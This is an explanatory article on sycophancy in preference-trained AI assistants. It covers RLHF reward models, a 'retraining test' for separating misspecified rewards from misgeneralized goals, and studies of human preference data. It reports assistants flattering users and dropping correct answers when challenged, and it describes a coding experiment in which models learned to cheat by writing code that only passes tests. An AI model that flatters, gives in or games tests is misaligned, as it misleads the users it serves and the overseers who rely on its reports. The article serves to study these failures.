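# Which reward was intended? Sycophancy, helpfulness training and the retraining test

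## Training on human preferences, and the test for what went wrong

An AI assistant is sycophantic when it agrees with, praises or defers to a user in order to please them, where the case does not warrant it. Sycophancy drew wide public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the update had made the model noticeably more eager to please. Many researchers suspect that sycophancy comes from the way developers train assistants. People compare or rate answers, and training makes the better-rated kind more common. When an assistant trained this way flatters its users, the fault may lie in the ratings or in what the model learned from them. One way to tell these apart is to imagine retraining the model on the reward its developers actually intended,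 and to ask whether the flattery would go away.

Soon after the withdrawal, the news site Futurism pitched ChatGPT a business peeling other people's oranges. Tangermann reported in *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You're Quitting Your Job* that the chatbot called it "such a quirky and fun idea!" and, when told that the user had quit a job to pursue it full-time, called the move "bold and exciting". What should training have rewarded here? A sober estimate of the demand for orange peeling would have been more accurate, but the praise was probably nicer to read, and a stranger paid to compare the two answers might have picked either. A user who had really resigned might rate the praise differently a year later than on that afternoon.

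### How preference training works

Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text, and usually tune it first on examples of good answers. Preference training comes next, most often as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and human annotators mark the one they prefer. Some developers now use another AI system for some of these comparisons.

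From the comparisons the developer trains a preference model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a score, which should be higher for answers that people prefer. The usual bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, it reads:

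$$P_x(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are two answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if the first answer scores one point higher, and about 88% if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

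Suppose 100 annotators see a frank answer and an enthusiastic answer to the orange-peeling plan, and 70 choose the enthusiastic one. In the best-fitting scores, that answer is ahead by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. This lead combines the effects of clearer prose, a friendlier tone and agreement with the user, so it doesn't show why the 70 chose as they did.

In the last step, the developer trains the assistant to score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Shapira and colleagues explain that, in the ideal case, this multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales the total to one, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the training favors high-scoring answers. If the starting model gave the frank and the enthusiastic answer equally often, then at $\beta = 1$ the trained assistant gives the enthusiastic one 70% of the time, matching the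 share of annotators who preferred it. At $\beta = 3$ it does so about 93% of the time, and gives the frank answer, which 30 annotators preferred, only about 7% of the time.

Best-of-N sampling applies the same pressure without retraining, by drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With four draws from the same starting model, it keeps a frank answer only if all four are frank, which happens one time in sixteen.

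Commercial training is more complicated than this. OpenAI describes combining reward signals from several sources and choosing how much weight to give each. Its April 2025 update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A model's *training reward* is the signal it was actually trained on, whatever the mixture.

### What counts as sycophancy

The clearest kind of sycophancy is agreeing with a user's factual error. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), the user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, and a sycophantic model agrees. The paper counts such agreement as sycophancy only if the model gives the right answer to a neutral prompt, which excludes models that agree because they can't subtract.

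In biased feedback, an assistant shifts its assessment of a piece of work toward the user's opinion of it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to math problems. They then repeated the request, adding that the user really liked or really disliked the piece. Comments on the same piece became more positive when the user said they liked it and more negative when they said they disliked it.

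Assistants also back down from correct answers when challenged. In an exchange from the same study, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user doubted the answer and asked whether it was sure, GPT-4 apologized and switched to India. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged. Sharma and colleagues grant that how far a model should defer is nuanced, since users are sometimes right.

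The last kind is validating a user's conduct, as when the user describes a quarrel and asks who was in the wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) takes such stories from "AITA" posts, in which people ask an online community of strangers to judge their behavior. An answer counts as sycophantic if it absolves a poster whom the community blamed. It also counts if the model absolves both sides when given each side's account in turn. This second criterion tests for inconsistency, so it doesn't rely on the community's verdict as the standard of good conduct, as the first does.

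Praise for a business plan falls between feedback and conduct, and more recent models still overdo this kind of praise. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found excessive praise in 53.9% of GPT-5.4's responses on moral reasoning and in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Claude's rate fell to 1.3% on economics questions and 0.3% on chemistry questions. Excessive praise is thus most common where there is no answer key to determine how much praise was due.

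Researchers define sycophancy differently. Shapira and colleagues study agreement with a false belief. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) does not require a factual error. It requires a cue from the user, a response that moves toward the cue, and a loss of independent judgement or appropriate correction. Warmth or agreement alone does not qualify. The orange-peeling praise may not be sycophancy under the narrower definition, because "quirky and fun" is hardly a false statement. It probably is under the broader one, since the user needed a warning and got praise instead.

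### A wrong reward or a wrong goal

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) call a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to correspond to its designer's actual preferences. They retell an experiment in which human feedback was supposed to teach a system to grab a ball with a claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, and the human supervisors rewarded it. If annotators reward agreement as such, a flattering assistant is likewise doing what its training rewarded.

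In goal misgeneralization, the opposite case, the reward is right but the model still learns to pursue something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10 and everything else gave 0. In every training level, the coin was at the far right end, next to a wall. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had apparently learned the easier of the two.

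Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and also tested what happened when they made the coin invisible. An agent trained in the default levels scored almost the same, so it had collected most of its coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues saw a slightly weaker effect, since their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

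Shah and colleagues also give the more demanding definition. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the new setting,

- the model has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal,
- its behavior is not consistent with that goal, and
- its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

The first condition separates a wrong goal from incompetence. A model counts as capable of a task if it would perform the task well after a little tuning, meaning a better prompt or far less training than it would need to learn the task from scratch. Shah and colleagues call this account of capability provisional, but it is easy to apply to sycophancy. A model that subtracts correctly when nobody suggests an answer is capable of correcting the user. ChatGPT also seems to have been capable of criticizing business plans. Tangermann reports that in the same round of tests it objected to a scheme for pooling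 the contents of people's piggy banks by mail, because postage could cost more than the coins were worth.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes how a faultless reward could produce something like sycophancy. Suppose a model is trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. Predicting the correct label and predicting the label that the human engineer would give are both optimal throughout training, so the model could learn either. If the engineer later makes a mistake, a model that learned to predict the engineer repeats it.

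### The retraining test

Richard Ngo's essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) comes closest to stating a retraining test. Neither of the 2022 papers on goal misgeneralization defines the term by such a test. "Outer" misalignment is a fault in the reward, and "inner" misalignment is a fault in what the model learned from it. On Ngo's account, a misaligned goal is an outer failure to the extent that different rewards during training could have prevented it. The failure is inner if the model is so strongly inclined toward the bad goal that changing the rewards would hardly help.

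Ngo's criterion allows any change to the rewards. The retraining test is a narrower, counterfactual version that makes one particular change. It needs a *reference reward*, meaning the reward taken to be the intended one, and it runs as follows:

1. Judge the behavior by the reference reward. If the behavior does well, there is no failure to explain.
2. Check whether the model is able to do what the reference reward favors. If not, the verdict is lack of ability.
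3. Train again from the same start and on the same situations, with the reference reward in place of the training reward. If the failure disappears, the training reward was at fault (a misspecified reward). If the failure remains, the learned goal was at fault (goal misgeneralization).

In CoinRun, the third step hardly needs to be run. The reference reward is "get the coin", and the training reward was already given only for getting the coin. Retraining would use the same rewards and should produce the same kind of agent, so the learned goal was at fault. Scattering the coins did fix the problem, but it changed the training levels, not the reward. The test has to keep the training situations fixed, because otherwise a fix that came from more varied training would look like evidence that the reward was at fault.

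The test does not always give a clear answer. Ngo points out that rewards and the model's own leanings both contribute to everything it does, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a flawed reward and bad generalization can occur together. If they do, the failure could persist after retraining even though the original reward was also wrong. The random numbers with which training begins can also affect which of several equally rewarded goals a model ends up with, so one retraining run would be weak evidence.

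For language models, it can be unclear what the training rewarded in the first place. Shah and colleagues ran into this problem with their one possible example from preference training. OpenAI wanted its model InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Perhaps it had seen mostly innocent questions in training and had learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so they might have preferred the shoplifting tips, in which case the model had learned what they rewarded. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the annotators had been split. Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

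The intended reward is clear when the goal is "get the coin", because a program can check whether the agent got it and nobody with a stake in the game wants the agent to do anything else. "Be helpful" is harder to pin down. People want different things from the same answer, and no program can check whether it was helpful until somebody has decided whose wants count. OpenAI calls defining the correct set of reward signals "a difficult question" and lists, among other considerations, whether answers are correct, whether they follow the company's written rules and whether users like them. The main candidates for the reference reward are accuracy, the approval of annotators, the judgement of users (on the spot or after they have seen how the advice turned out) and the developer's written rules.

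## How the verdict changes with the reference reward

The retraining test uses the reference reward both to decide whether a behavior is a failure and to train the model in the new run. In CoinRun this hardly matters, because "get the coin" serves both purposes and there is no competing reference. When an assistant praises a weak poem, there are competing references, and the same praise can be a failure under one and a success under another. The new run then pushes the model toward whatever the chosen reference rewards.

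Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the ideal one the designers have in mind ("wishes"), the one they build into training ("blueprint"), and the one that best describes what the system does ("behaviour"). A gap between wishes and blueprint is a misspecified reward, and a gap between blueprint and behaviour is goal misgeneralization. This scheme assumes a single set of wishes. If annotators, users and developers each have their own, the diagnosis can change depending on whose wishes are used, even if the blueprint and behaviour stay the same.

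### A decision procedure with four verdicts

The retraining test has three steps and four possible verdicts: no failure, lack of ability, reward at fault, or learned goal at fault. The test needs a single reference reward, chosen before the first step and used in all three.

In the first step, a model passes if it does about as well on the reference reward as a model ideally trained on that reward. Even ideal training doesn't produce the top-scoring answer every time, because preference training penalizes drift from the starting model. If the test required perfect behavior, a model could fail even when judged by the reward it was ideally trained on.

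The ability in the second step also depends on the reference reward. A model has to tell weak poems from good ones to satisfy a poetry editor, but it may only need to recognize what the poet hopes to hear if the goal is to satisfy the poet on the spot.

Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* starts from a similar set of four outcomes but does not retrain the model. In a new situation, a model may act incompetently, competently and desirably, or competently but undesirably. In the last case, Ngo scores the behavior on the original reward. A high score means the reward was misspecified, and a low score means the goal misgeneralized. This takes much less work than retraining. But calling behavior undesirable already assumes a reference reward, and Ngo warns that in very unfamiliar situations there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward.

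A developer who takes the training reward as the reference can never find that reward at fault, because retraining would repeat the original run. The developer would have to attribute any failure to the learned goal or to a lack of ability.

### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

To see how far the reference can move the verdict, one needs to know what training on a given reward would do. Shapira and colleagues work this out for ideal training. Take a single prompt and sort the starting model's possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that don't. Let $p$ be the share that agree. Since ideal training reweights each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, what counts is the average weight in each group. If $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average among the others, the share of agreeing answers after training is

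$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

This is larger than $p$ exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, so agreement with a false claim rises if and only if agreeing answers get the larger average exponential weight. The size of the change also contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero for a model that initially almost never agrees with the claim. Shapira and colleagues are mainly interested in false beliefs, but their theorem covers any behavior that an answer either shows or doesn't, such as praising a weak poem.

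The average *weight* differs from the average reward because a few very high scores can dominate an average of exponentials. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case. For a numerical illustration, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine in ten frank answers score 0, and the remaining frank answers are brilliant and score 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average reward (1 against 0.5). If 30% of answers agreed at the start, weak training with $\beta = 0.2$ raises this slightly, to 31%. With $\beta = 1$, agreement drops to 7% because the brilliant frank answers get far more weight than the others.

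Counting wins can also mislead. Suppose four-fifths of the agreeing answers are sensible and beat frank answers 65% of the time, while the rest are so absurdly gushing that they win only 1% of the time. Annotators then prefer agreement in 52% of comparisons, yet agreeing answers have the lower average reward, because the few heavy losses lower the average more than the many narrow wins raise it.

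The formula is simpler if all agreeing answers beat all frank ones by the same reward gap, $\Delta$:

$$\text{agreement rate}=\frac{p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}{p\,e^{\beta\Delta}+1-p}$$

When the Bradley-Terry model fits the judges' choices, $\Delta$ is the log-odds that a judge prefers the agreeing answer. Training then multiplies the starting odds of agreement by the judge's own odds raised to the power $\beta$. With $\beta = 5$, a judge who is only slightly in favor of agreement counts five times over. (Shapira and colleagues did find positive gaps on many prompts in real preference models, and they derive a penalty that would cancel the effect.)

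### One model, four references

Suppose a user sends a weak poem, says it is ready for publication, and asks whether the assistant agrees. The starting model agrees 30% of the time, so $p = 0.30$. Let $\beta = 5$. Three groups compare an agreeing answer with a frank one. Annotators prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, users 65%, and informed reviewers (here, poetry magazine editors) 20%.

All of these numbers are invented, but there is some reason to put users above annotators. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent annotators do, because these raters share any misconceptions in their prompts.

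The annotators' odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22, and the fifth power of that is 2.73. Multiplying the starting odds of 30 to 70 by 2.73 gives 1.17, an agreement rate of about 54%. The fifth power of the users' odds of 65 to 35 is about 22, which gives an agreement rate of about 90%. The fifth power of the reviewers' odds of 1 to 4 is about 1 to 1,000, which gives an agreement rate of about 0.04%, or one answer in 2,400.

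A developer might also average the annotators' and the reviewers' rewards. The gaps are 0.20 for the annotators and −1.39 for the reviewers, so the average is −0.59 and agreement is about 2%. The reviewers have more influence on this equally weighted average because their preference is far stronger. The annotators would need about 87% of the weight before the blended reward stopped reducing agreement.

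Suppose the developer now trains the assistant on annotators' approval, and as a result it agrees 54% of the time. Suppose also that it can tell the poem is weak. The table shows the verdict on this one model under each reference reward.

| Reference reward | Agreement after ideal training on it | Verdict on the model that agrees 54% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' approval | 54% | No failure |
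| Users' approval | 90% | Too little agreement: the reward is at fault, but for too much frankness |
| Informed reviewers' judgement | 0.04% | Too much agreement: the reward is at fault |
| Equal blend of annotators and reviewers | 2% | Too much agreement: the reward is at fault |

The two sides of a dispute about sycophancy could accept every number in this table and still disagree about whether anything went wrong, because they differ over whose preferences the assistant should serve. More measurements of the model wouldn't settle that question.

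If the annotators' preferences are the reference, the preference model has worked properly. Shapira and colleagues regard a tilt toward wrong answers as a specification failure when the reward comes from a program that checks correctness, but as a "statistical footprint" of people's choices when the reward is learned from those choices. They still count agreement with false beliefs as the failure, so they are judging by a standard of truth that did not come from the annotators.

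An assistant can agree too seldom even by a reference reward stricter than users' own approval, since users are sometimes right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position when the user endorses it and when a source described as reliable does. In half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the user or source supplied the correct answer. Models that adopted the user's position more often also tended to adopt the source's more often, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models. Some changes that lower measured sycophancy may therefore just make a model less willing to change its answers, even when they are wrong.

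*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found a similar trade-off. Its two-turn test separates giving in to unsupported pressure from revising an answer in light of real evidence. Common remedies for giving in often made models worse at revising. A reference reward that only penalized agreement would miss this harm, because it would return "no failure" for a model that never changed its answer.

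The verdicts in the table depend less on $\beta$ than the rates do. At $\beta = 1$, the annotators' reward would lead to agreement 34% of the time, the users' 44% and the reviewers' 10%. The order is the same, so the model trained on annotators' approval would still agree too little for the users and too much for the reviewers. But the differences are smaller and might be hard to tell from noise in a small evaluation.

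Best-of-N sampling takes less compute than retraining, but here it fails to reproduce one of the verdicts. When the gap is constant, it keeps an agreeing answer whenever at least one draw agrees, however slightly the judge prefers agreement. With four draws, that happens 76% of the time under both the annotators' and the users' rewards, so the difference between "no failure" and "too little agreement" disappears. Under the reviewers' reward, it keeps an agreeing answer only if all four draws agree, which happens less than 1% of the time, so the reviewers' verdict stays the same.

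The starting rate matters too, and 30% may be too low for real models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured sycophancy at each published stage of training in three small open models. After being tuned on example answers but before any preference training, the models abandoned correct answers under pressure in 51% to 61% of cases. They also sided with the user's stated opinion 80% to 92% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

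A model retrained "from the same start" inherits such habits. Suppose a model agrees 90% of the time at the start, and the reference's judges prefer frankness 55% of the time. Ideal training with $\beta = 5$ lowers agreement only to 77%. An observer who expected the flattery to disappear might blame the learned goal, even though this reward should produce that result at this strength. With $\beta = 20$, agreement would fall to 14%. So when a failure has shrunk but not disappeared, one should check whether stronger training on the same reward removes it before blaming the learned goal.

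### Judging by one reward and retraining on another

The procedure goes wrong if the reward changes between judging and retraining. Suppose the developer shows the assistant's answers to the magazine editors, who object to the praise. The developer accepts their objection but retrains the model on the annotators' comparisons because they are already available. The new model agrees 54% of the time, as the old one did. The failure seems to have persisted after retraining, so the learned goal seems to be at fault.

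This verdict is false. The second run used the same reward as the first and produced the same model. Had the developer retrained on the reviewers' judgement, agreement would have fallen to 0.04% and the verdict would have been that the reward was at fault. The mistake also leads to the wrong remedy. A developer who thinks the model learned the wrong goal would naturally try more varied training prompts, but if the same annotators compare the answers, the model will only learn the same flattery on more subjects.

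The opposite mistake is also possible. A developer who judges the model by annotators' approval has no failure to explain. If the developer retrains on the reviewers' reward anyway, the praise nearly vanishes, but the new model is worse by the annotators' standard, so it would be wrong to conclude that the old reward was at fault.

Such mix-ups are easy with words like "helpful", which a company's guidelines, its annotators and its critics can all use in different senses. InstructGPT's shoplifting tips may be a real case. Ngo and colleagues cite such answers, which Shah and colleagues had discussed, as a conjectured example of goal misgeneralization rather than reward misspecification. That classification would be right only if the reward had discouraged such answers in training, and the annotators may have preferred them. Anyone who judges the tips by harmlessness, and then assumes that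 the annotators' comparisons were based on the same standard, repeats the poetry developer's mistake.

One safeguard takes little work and borrows from Ngo's version of the test. Before retraining, the developer can score some of the offending answers, and some better ones, with the reward intended for the new run. If the offending answers score higher, that reward doesn't express the standard they were judged by, so training on it can't test whether the standard would have worked.

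### Failures on prompts that training did not cover

The formula for agreement describes only ideal training, and only on the training prompts. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, a preference model that can represent them, and an optimizer that reaches the exact optimum. Under these assumptions, a model judged and retrained on the same reward reaches the optimum for that reward. The learned goal can therefore never be at fault, and any evidence that it is must come from outside the formula.

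Suppose the developer retrains correctly, on the reviewers' reward, but all the training poems rhyme. Agreement on rhymed poems falls to 0.04%, as predicted. Then users start sending prose poems, and the model praises 20% of the bad ones. If it can't tell that they are bad, the verdict is lack of ability. If it ranks them correctly when nobody mentions having written them, it is capable of frankness but still flatters, even though its reward favored frankness throughout. In that case, the learned goal is at fault relative to the reviewers' reward. Perhaps the model has learned to be frank about clumsy rhymes but not about weak poems in general.

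If the original model, trained on annotators' approval, had praised 54% of the bad prose poems, then changing the reward removed 34 percentage points of the failure and left 20. Giving this failure a single cause would be misleading. Like the other verdicts, "learned goal at fault" also depends on the reference reward, because users who want praise 90% of the time would complain that 20% is far too little.

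Shah and colleagues describe an agent that similarly deferred too much. It earned rewards by visiting colored spheres in the right order, and in training it often had a partner that knew the order, so it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it could see that it was repeatedly penalized. It was never rewarded for following as such, but following the partner during training also meant visiting the spheres in the right order, just as being agreeable may also mean being right when most users are right.

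A language model's training has produced something close to the case of the prose poems. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model with published training data. They asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers. One stage of OLMo 3's training was direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate preference model. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before this stage and 32% of the time after it.

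In the comparisons where exactly one of two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the premise was true. On a simple reading of the formula, agreement with false claims should therefore have fallen. But the situation in the evaluation was nearly absent from the training data. Only 11 examples (0.004%) had a user correcting a fact, and none of them showed the model wrongly giving in.

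In about half of the data, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model of the same family. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in, and OLMo 3 seems to have learned this tendency along with the better answers. If the reference reward is accuracy, the case has most of the features of a wrongly learned goal, because OLMo 3 could keep to the right answer and the comparisons mostly favored accuracy.

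Two further experiments complicate this verdict. When Blank and colleagues trained on the large-and-small pairs alone, the model gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%. So a different reward could have prevented the failure, which is Ngo's criterion for a fault in the reward. But the swapped reward favors a much weaker model's answers, which no developer intends. The retraining test is more useful here because it only allows switching to the intended reward.

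The other experiment used only the remaining comparisons, for which GPT-4.1 had picked the winning and losing answers from a pool of 23 models. It produced less than half of the increase, so a more sensible way of choosing preferred answers removed some of the failure but not all of it. Blank and colleagues tested only small models and one kind of sycophancy, but the result shows that comparisons can each look right and together teach a model to give in.

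Whether a reward was right may also depend on how much of the answer it covers. The experiment in *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* concerned coding tasks in which a model can cheat by writing code that only passes the tests. The researchers prompted a model to cheat, threw away every solution that did, and trained on the honest remainder without the prompt. GPT-4o nevertheless cheated more afterwards. About half of the retained solutions came with reasoning that mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. (GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after the training.)

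If the reference reward covers only the finished code, the training signal was correct and the learned goal is at fault. The reward is at fault if the reference also covers the reasoning, because the signal then gave many solutions higher scores than they deserved. The same applies when a model gives a frank verdict on a poem but reaches it only after working out how it might please the poet, since a reviewer who sees only the verdict would give it full marks.

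## Do human ratings and preference models favor sycophantic answers?

The poem example assumed that annotators prefer agreement 55% of the time. Since 2023 several groups have tried to measure the real figure, which varies with whose choices they count and what the user had claimed. Even a reliable figure would not be enough to predict how a trained assistant behaves, because a preference model can learn to favor agreement even if its annotators did not, and training on its scores can raise some kinds of sycophancy while lowering others. *Don't Blame The Preferences* argues that researchers have often blamed preference training for sycophancy without checking how sycophantic the model was beforehand.

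### What people choose

The earliest large analysis used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers compared pairs of answers. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from its helpfulness portion on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights and converts the sum into a probability with the same curve $\sigma$ that the Bradley-Terry model uses. A feature's weight estimates how much it helps an answer when the other 22 features are equal. On pairs not used in the fitting, the regression predicted the crowdworkers' choice 71.3% of the time. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right about 72% of the time, so the 23 features seem to capture most of what such a model can learn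 from these comparisons.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, or from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. An answer that endorses a false belief therefore gains from matching the user's view but loses from being untruthful, and the regression alone doesn't show which effect is larger in a given case. Small differences still matter once training amplifies them. If annotators in the poem example preferred agreement 56% of the time instead of 55%, the trained agreement rate would be 59% instead of 54%.

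In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which an answer protects the user's self-image more than it should. They compared how often preferred and rejected answers validate the user's feelings and perspective, avoid clear guidance, and accept the user's framing of the problem. Across 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets, 38% of preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33% of rejected ones, and 58% avoided clear guidance, compared with 54%. In 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF, the figures were 5% and 4% for validation, and 47% and 41% for avoiding clear guidance. All four differences were statistically significant. Preferred and rejected answers did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing in either set.

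These small differences are between all the preferred answers and all the rejected ones, including many pairs in which both answers validate or neither does. If validation in one answer were independent of validation in the other, 38% against 33% would mean that the validating answer wins about 55% of the pairs in which only one answer validates. It probably wins somewhat more often, because some requests invite validation from any model and so produce fewer mixed pairs. But the comparison does not adjust for the answers' other qualities, and telling a nervous new parent that their feelings are normal may be good advice.

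Sharma and colleagues ran a cleaner test using 266 misconceptions, about half of them from the TruthfulQA question set and a podcast on bad nutrition advice, and the rest from GPT-4. For each misconception, five crowdworkers without internet access compared an answer that corrected the user and explained why with one that argued persuasively for the misconception. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder to recognize. The crowdworkers were not chosen for holding the misconceptions, so their mistakes may show only that a good argument for a falsehood can fool a non-expert. Collecting more such votes would not fix that problem, and neither would asking the crowdworkers to favor flattery less.

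The most detailed study of people's choices is *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). It counts agreement as sycophancy only when the agreement validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The study uses data from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries choose among four answers. The researchers started with up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept the 41,783 in which the user made some claim.

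An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user (0) to explicitly endorsing the claim (6), and separately labeled whether the claim was valid. The main measure is how often the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus how often it was less agreeable. The last column of the table is calculated from the other columns and excludes ties.

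| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | More agreeable answer's share of wins, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

In every dataset, the most common result was a tie, with both answers equally agreeable, so most choices could not have been about agreement. Where the answers differed, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in two of the datasets. This is slightly more often than the HH-RLHF regression would suggest, as expected, because the regression controls for the answers' other features and this count doesn't. The two results are less independent than they look, because both rely on HH-RLHF, as does half of the evidence in *ELEPHANT*.

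The overall gaps mix cases in which agreement is right with cases in which it is wrong. On valid factual claims, agreement led by 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Those leads are not a concern, since the agreeing answer is usually the correct one there. The results for invalid claims about morals or relationships are more informative, with agreement leading by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF but trailing by 2.3 in Community Alignment. The pattern was similar for contested claims about the nature of AI, at +12.1, +11.1 and −3.2 points.

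Some of these subgroups may be small, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues report any with more than 100 cases. At that minimum size, the standard error would be between five and seven points, so a deficit of 2.3 points could easily be due to chance, but a lead of 23.4 points very probably could not. The grader's labels are another source of error, though probably a modest one. The grader agreed with the majority of three human labelers on 275 of 299 answers and with expert judgements on 92.9% of another 99. Two other AI graders found overall gaps in the same direction.

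The stakes of the claim made no consistent difference. From low to high stakes, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and stayed near zero in Community Alignment. People did lean more toward validation when the user seemed closed to disagreement, though such users may be the ones who most need to hear an objection.

These results weaken the broad claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Much of the preference is for agreement with claims that deserve it, and in one dataset it seems to vanish or reverse when they don't. If annotators simply liked agreement, the preference should appear everywhere and be clearest where agreement is wrong, because accuracy can't explain it there. Preferred answers in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement. The datasets also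 differ in who judged the answers and under what instructions, so no single number describes human feedback in general.

But a narrower version of the claim holds. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favored agreement with bad moral claims, so a developer who trained on those votes would reward that agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a dataset full of valid claims may teach a model to link agreement with reward in general, even if the dataset rewards agreement for good reasons.

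An example with invented figures shows how large that second effect could be. Suppose nine in ten users' claims are valid, and annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time for valid claims but only 45% of the time for invalid ones. Agreement then wins 58.5% of comparisons overall, and a preference model that can detect agreement but not validity will learn this average and apply it to every claim. If the starting model agrees with invalid claims 30% of the time, ideal training with $\beta = 5$ raises this to 70%. Training on the annotators' actual preferences for invalid claims would have lowered it to 14%. If annotators' approval is the reference reward, the preference model's reward is at fault in this case, even though the annotators correctly preferred the disagreeing answer to invalid claims more often than not.

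It is unknown whether anything like this happens with the real datasets. In this part of their work, Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the preference labels but did not train a model on them.

### What preference models score highly

Sharma and colleagues also used the misconceptions to test the preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023. Anthropic had trained this preference model partly on the HH-RLHF comparisons. For 95% of the misconceptions, it scored the persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction that only said the user was wrong. It usually favored the correction when an explanation was included, but in the hardest of eight difficulty groups it favored the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

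The 95% figure is less worrying than it sounds. People wrote the bare corrections, whereas another Anthropic preference model selected each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts. The sycophantic answers had therefore already been chosen to score well with a similar model, and some of their lead must come from length and detail. The 45% figure is more worrying, because both answers in that comparison made an argument. The difficulty groups were based on Claude 2's estimates of how likely each misconception was to be true, so the hardest group contains the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. Sharma and colleagues call the dataset a proof of concept and recommend a larger one with better fact-checking.

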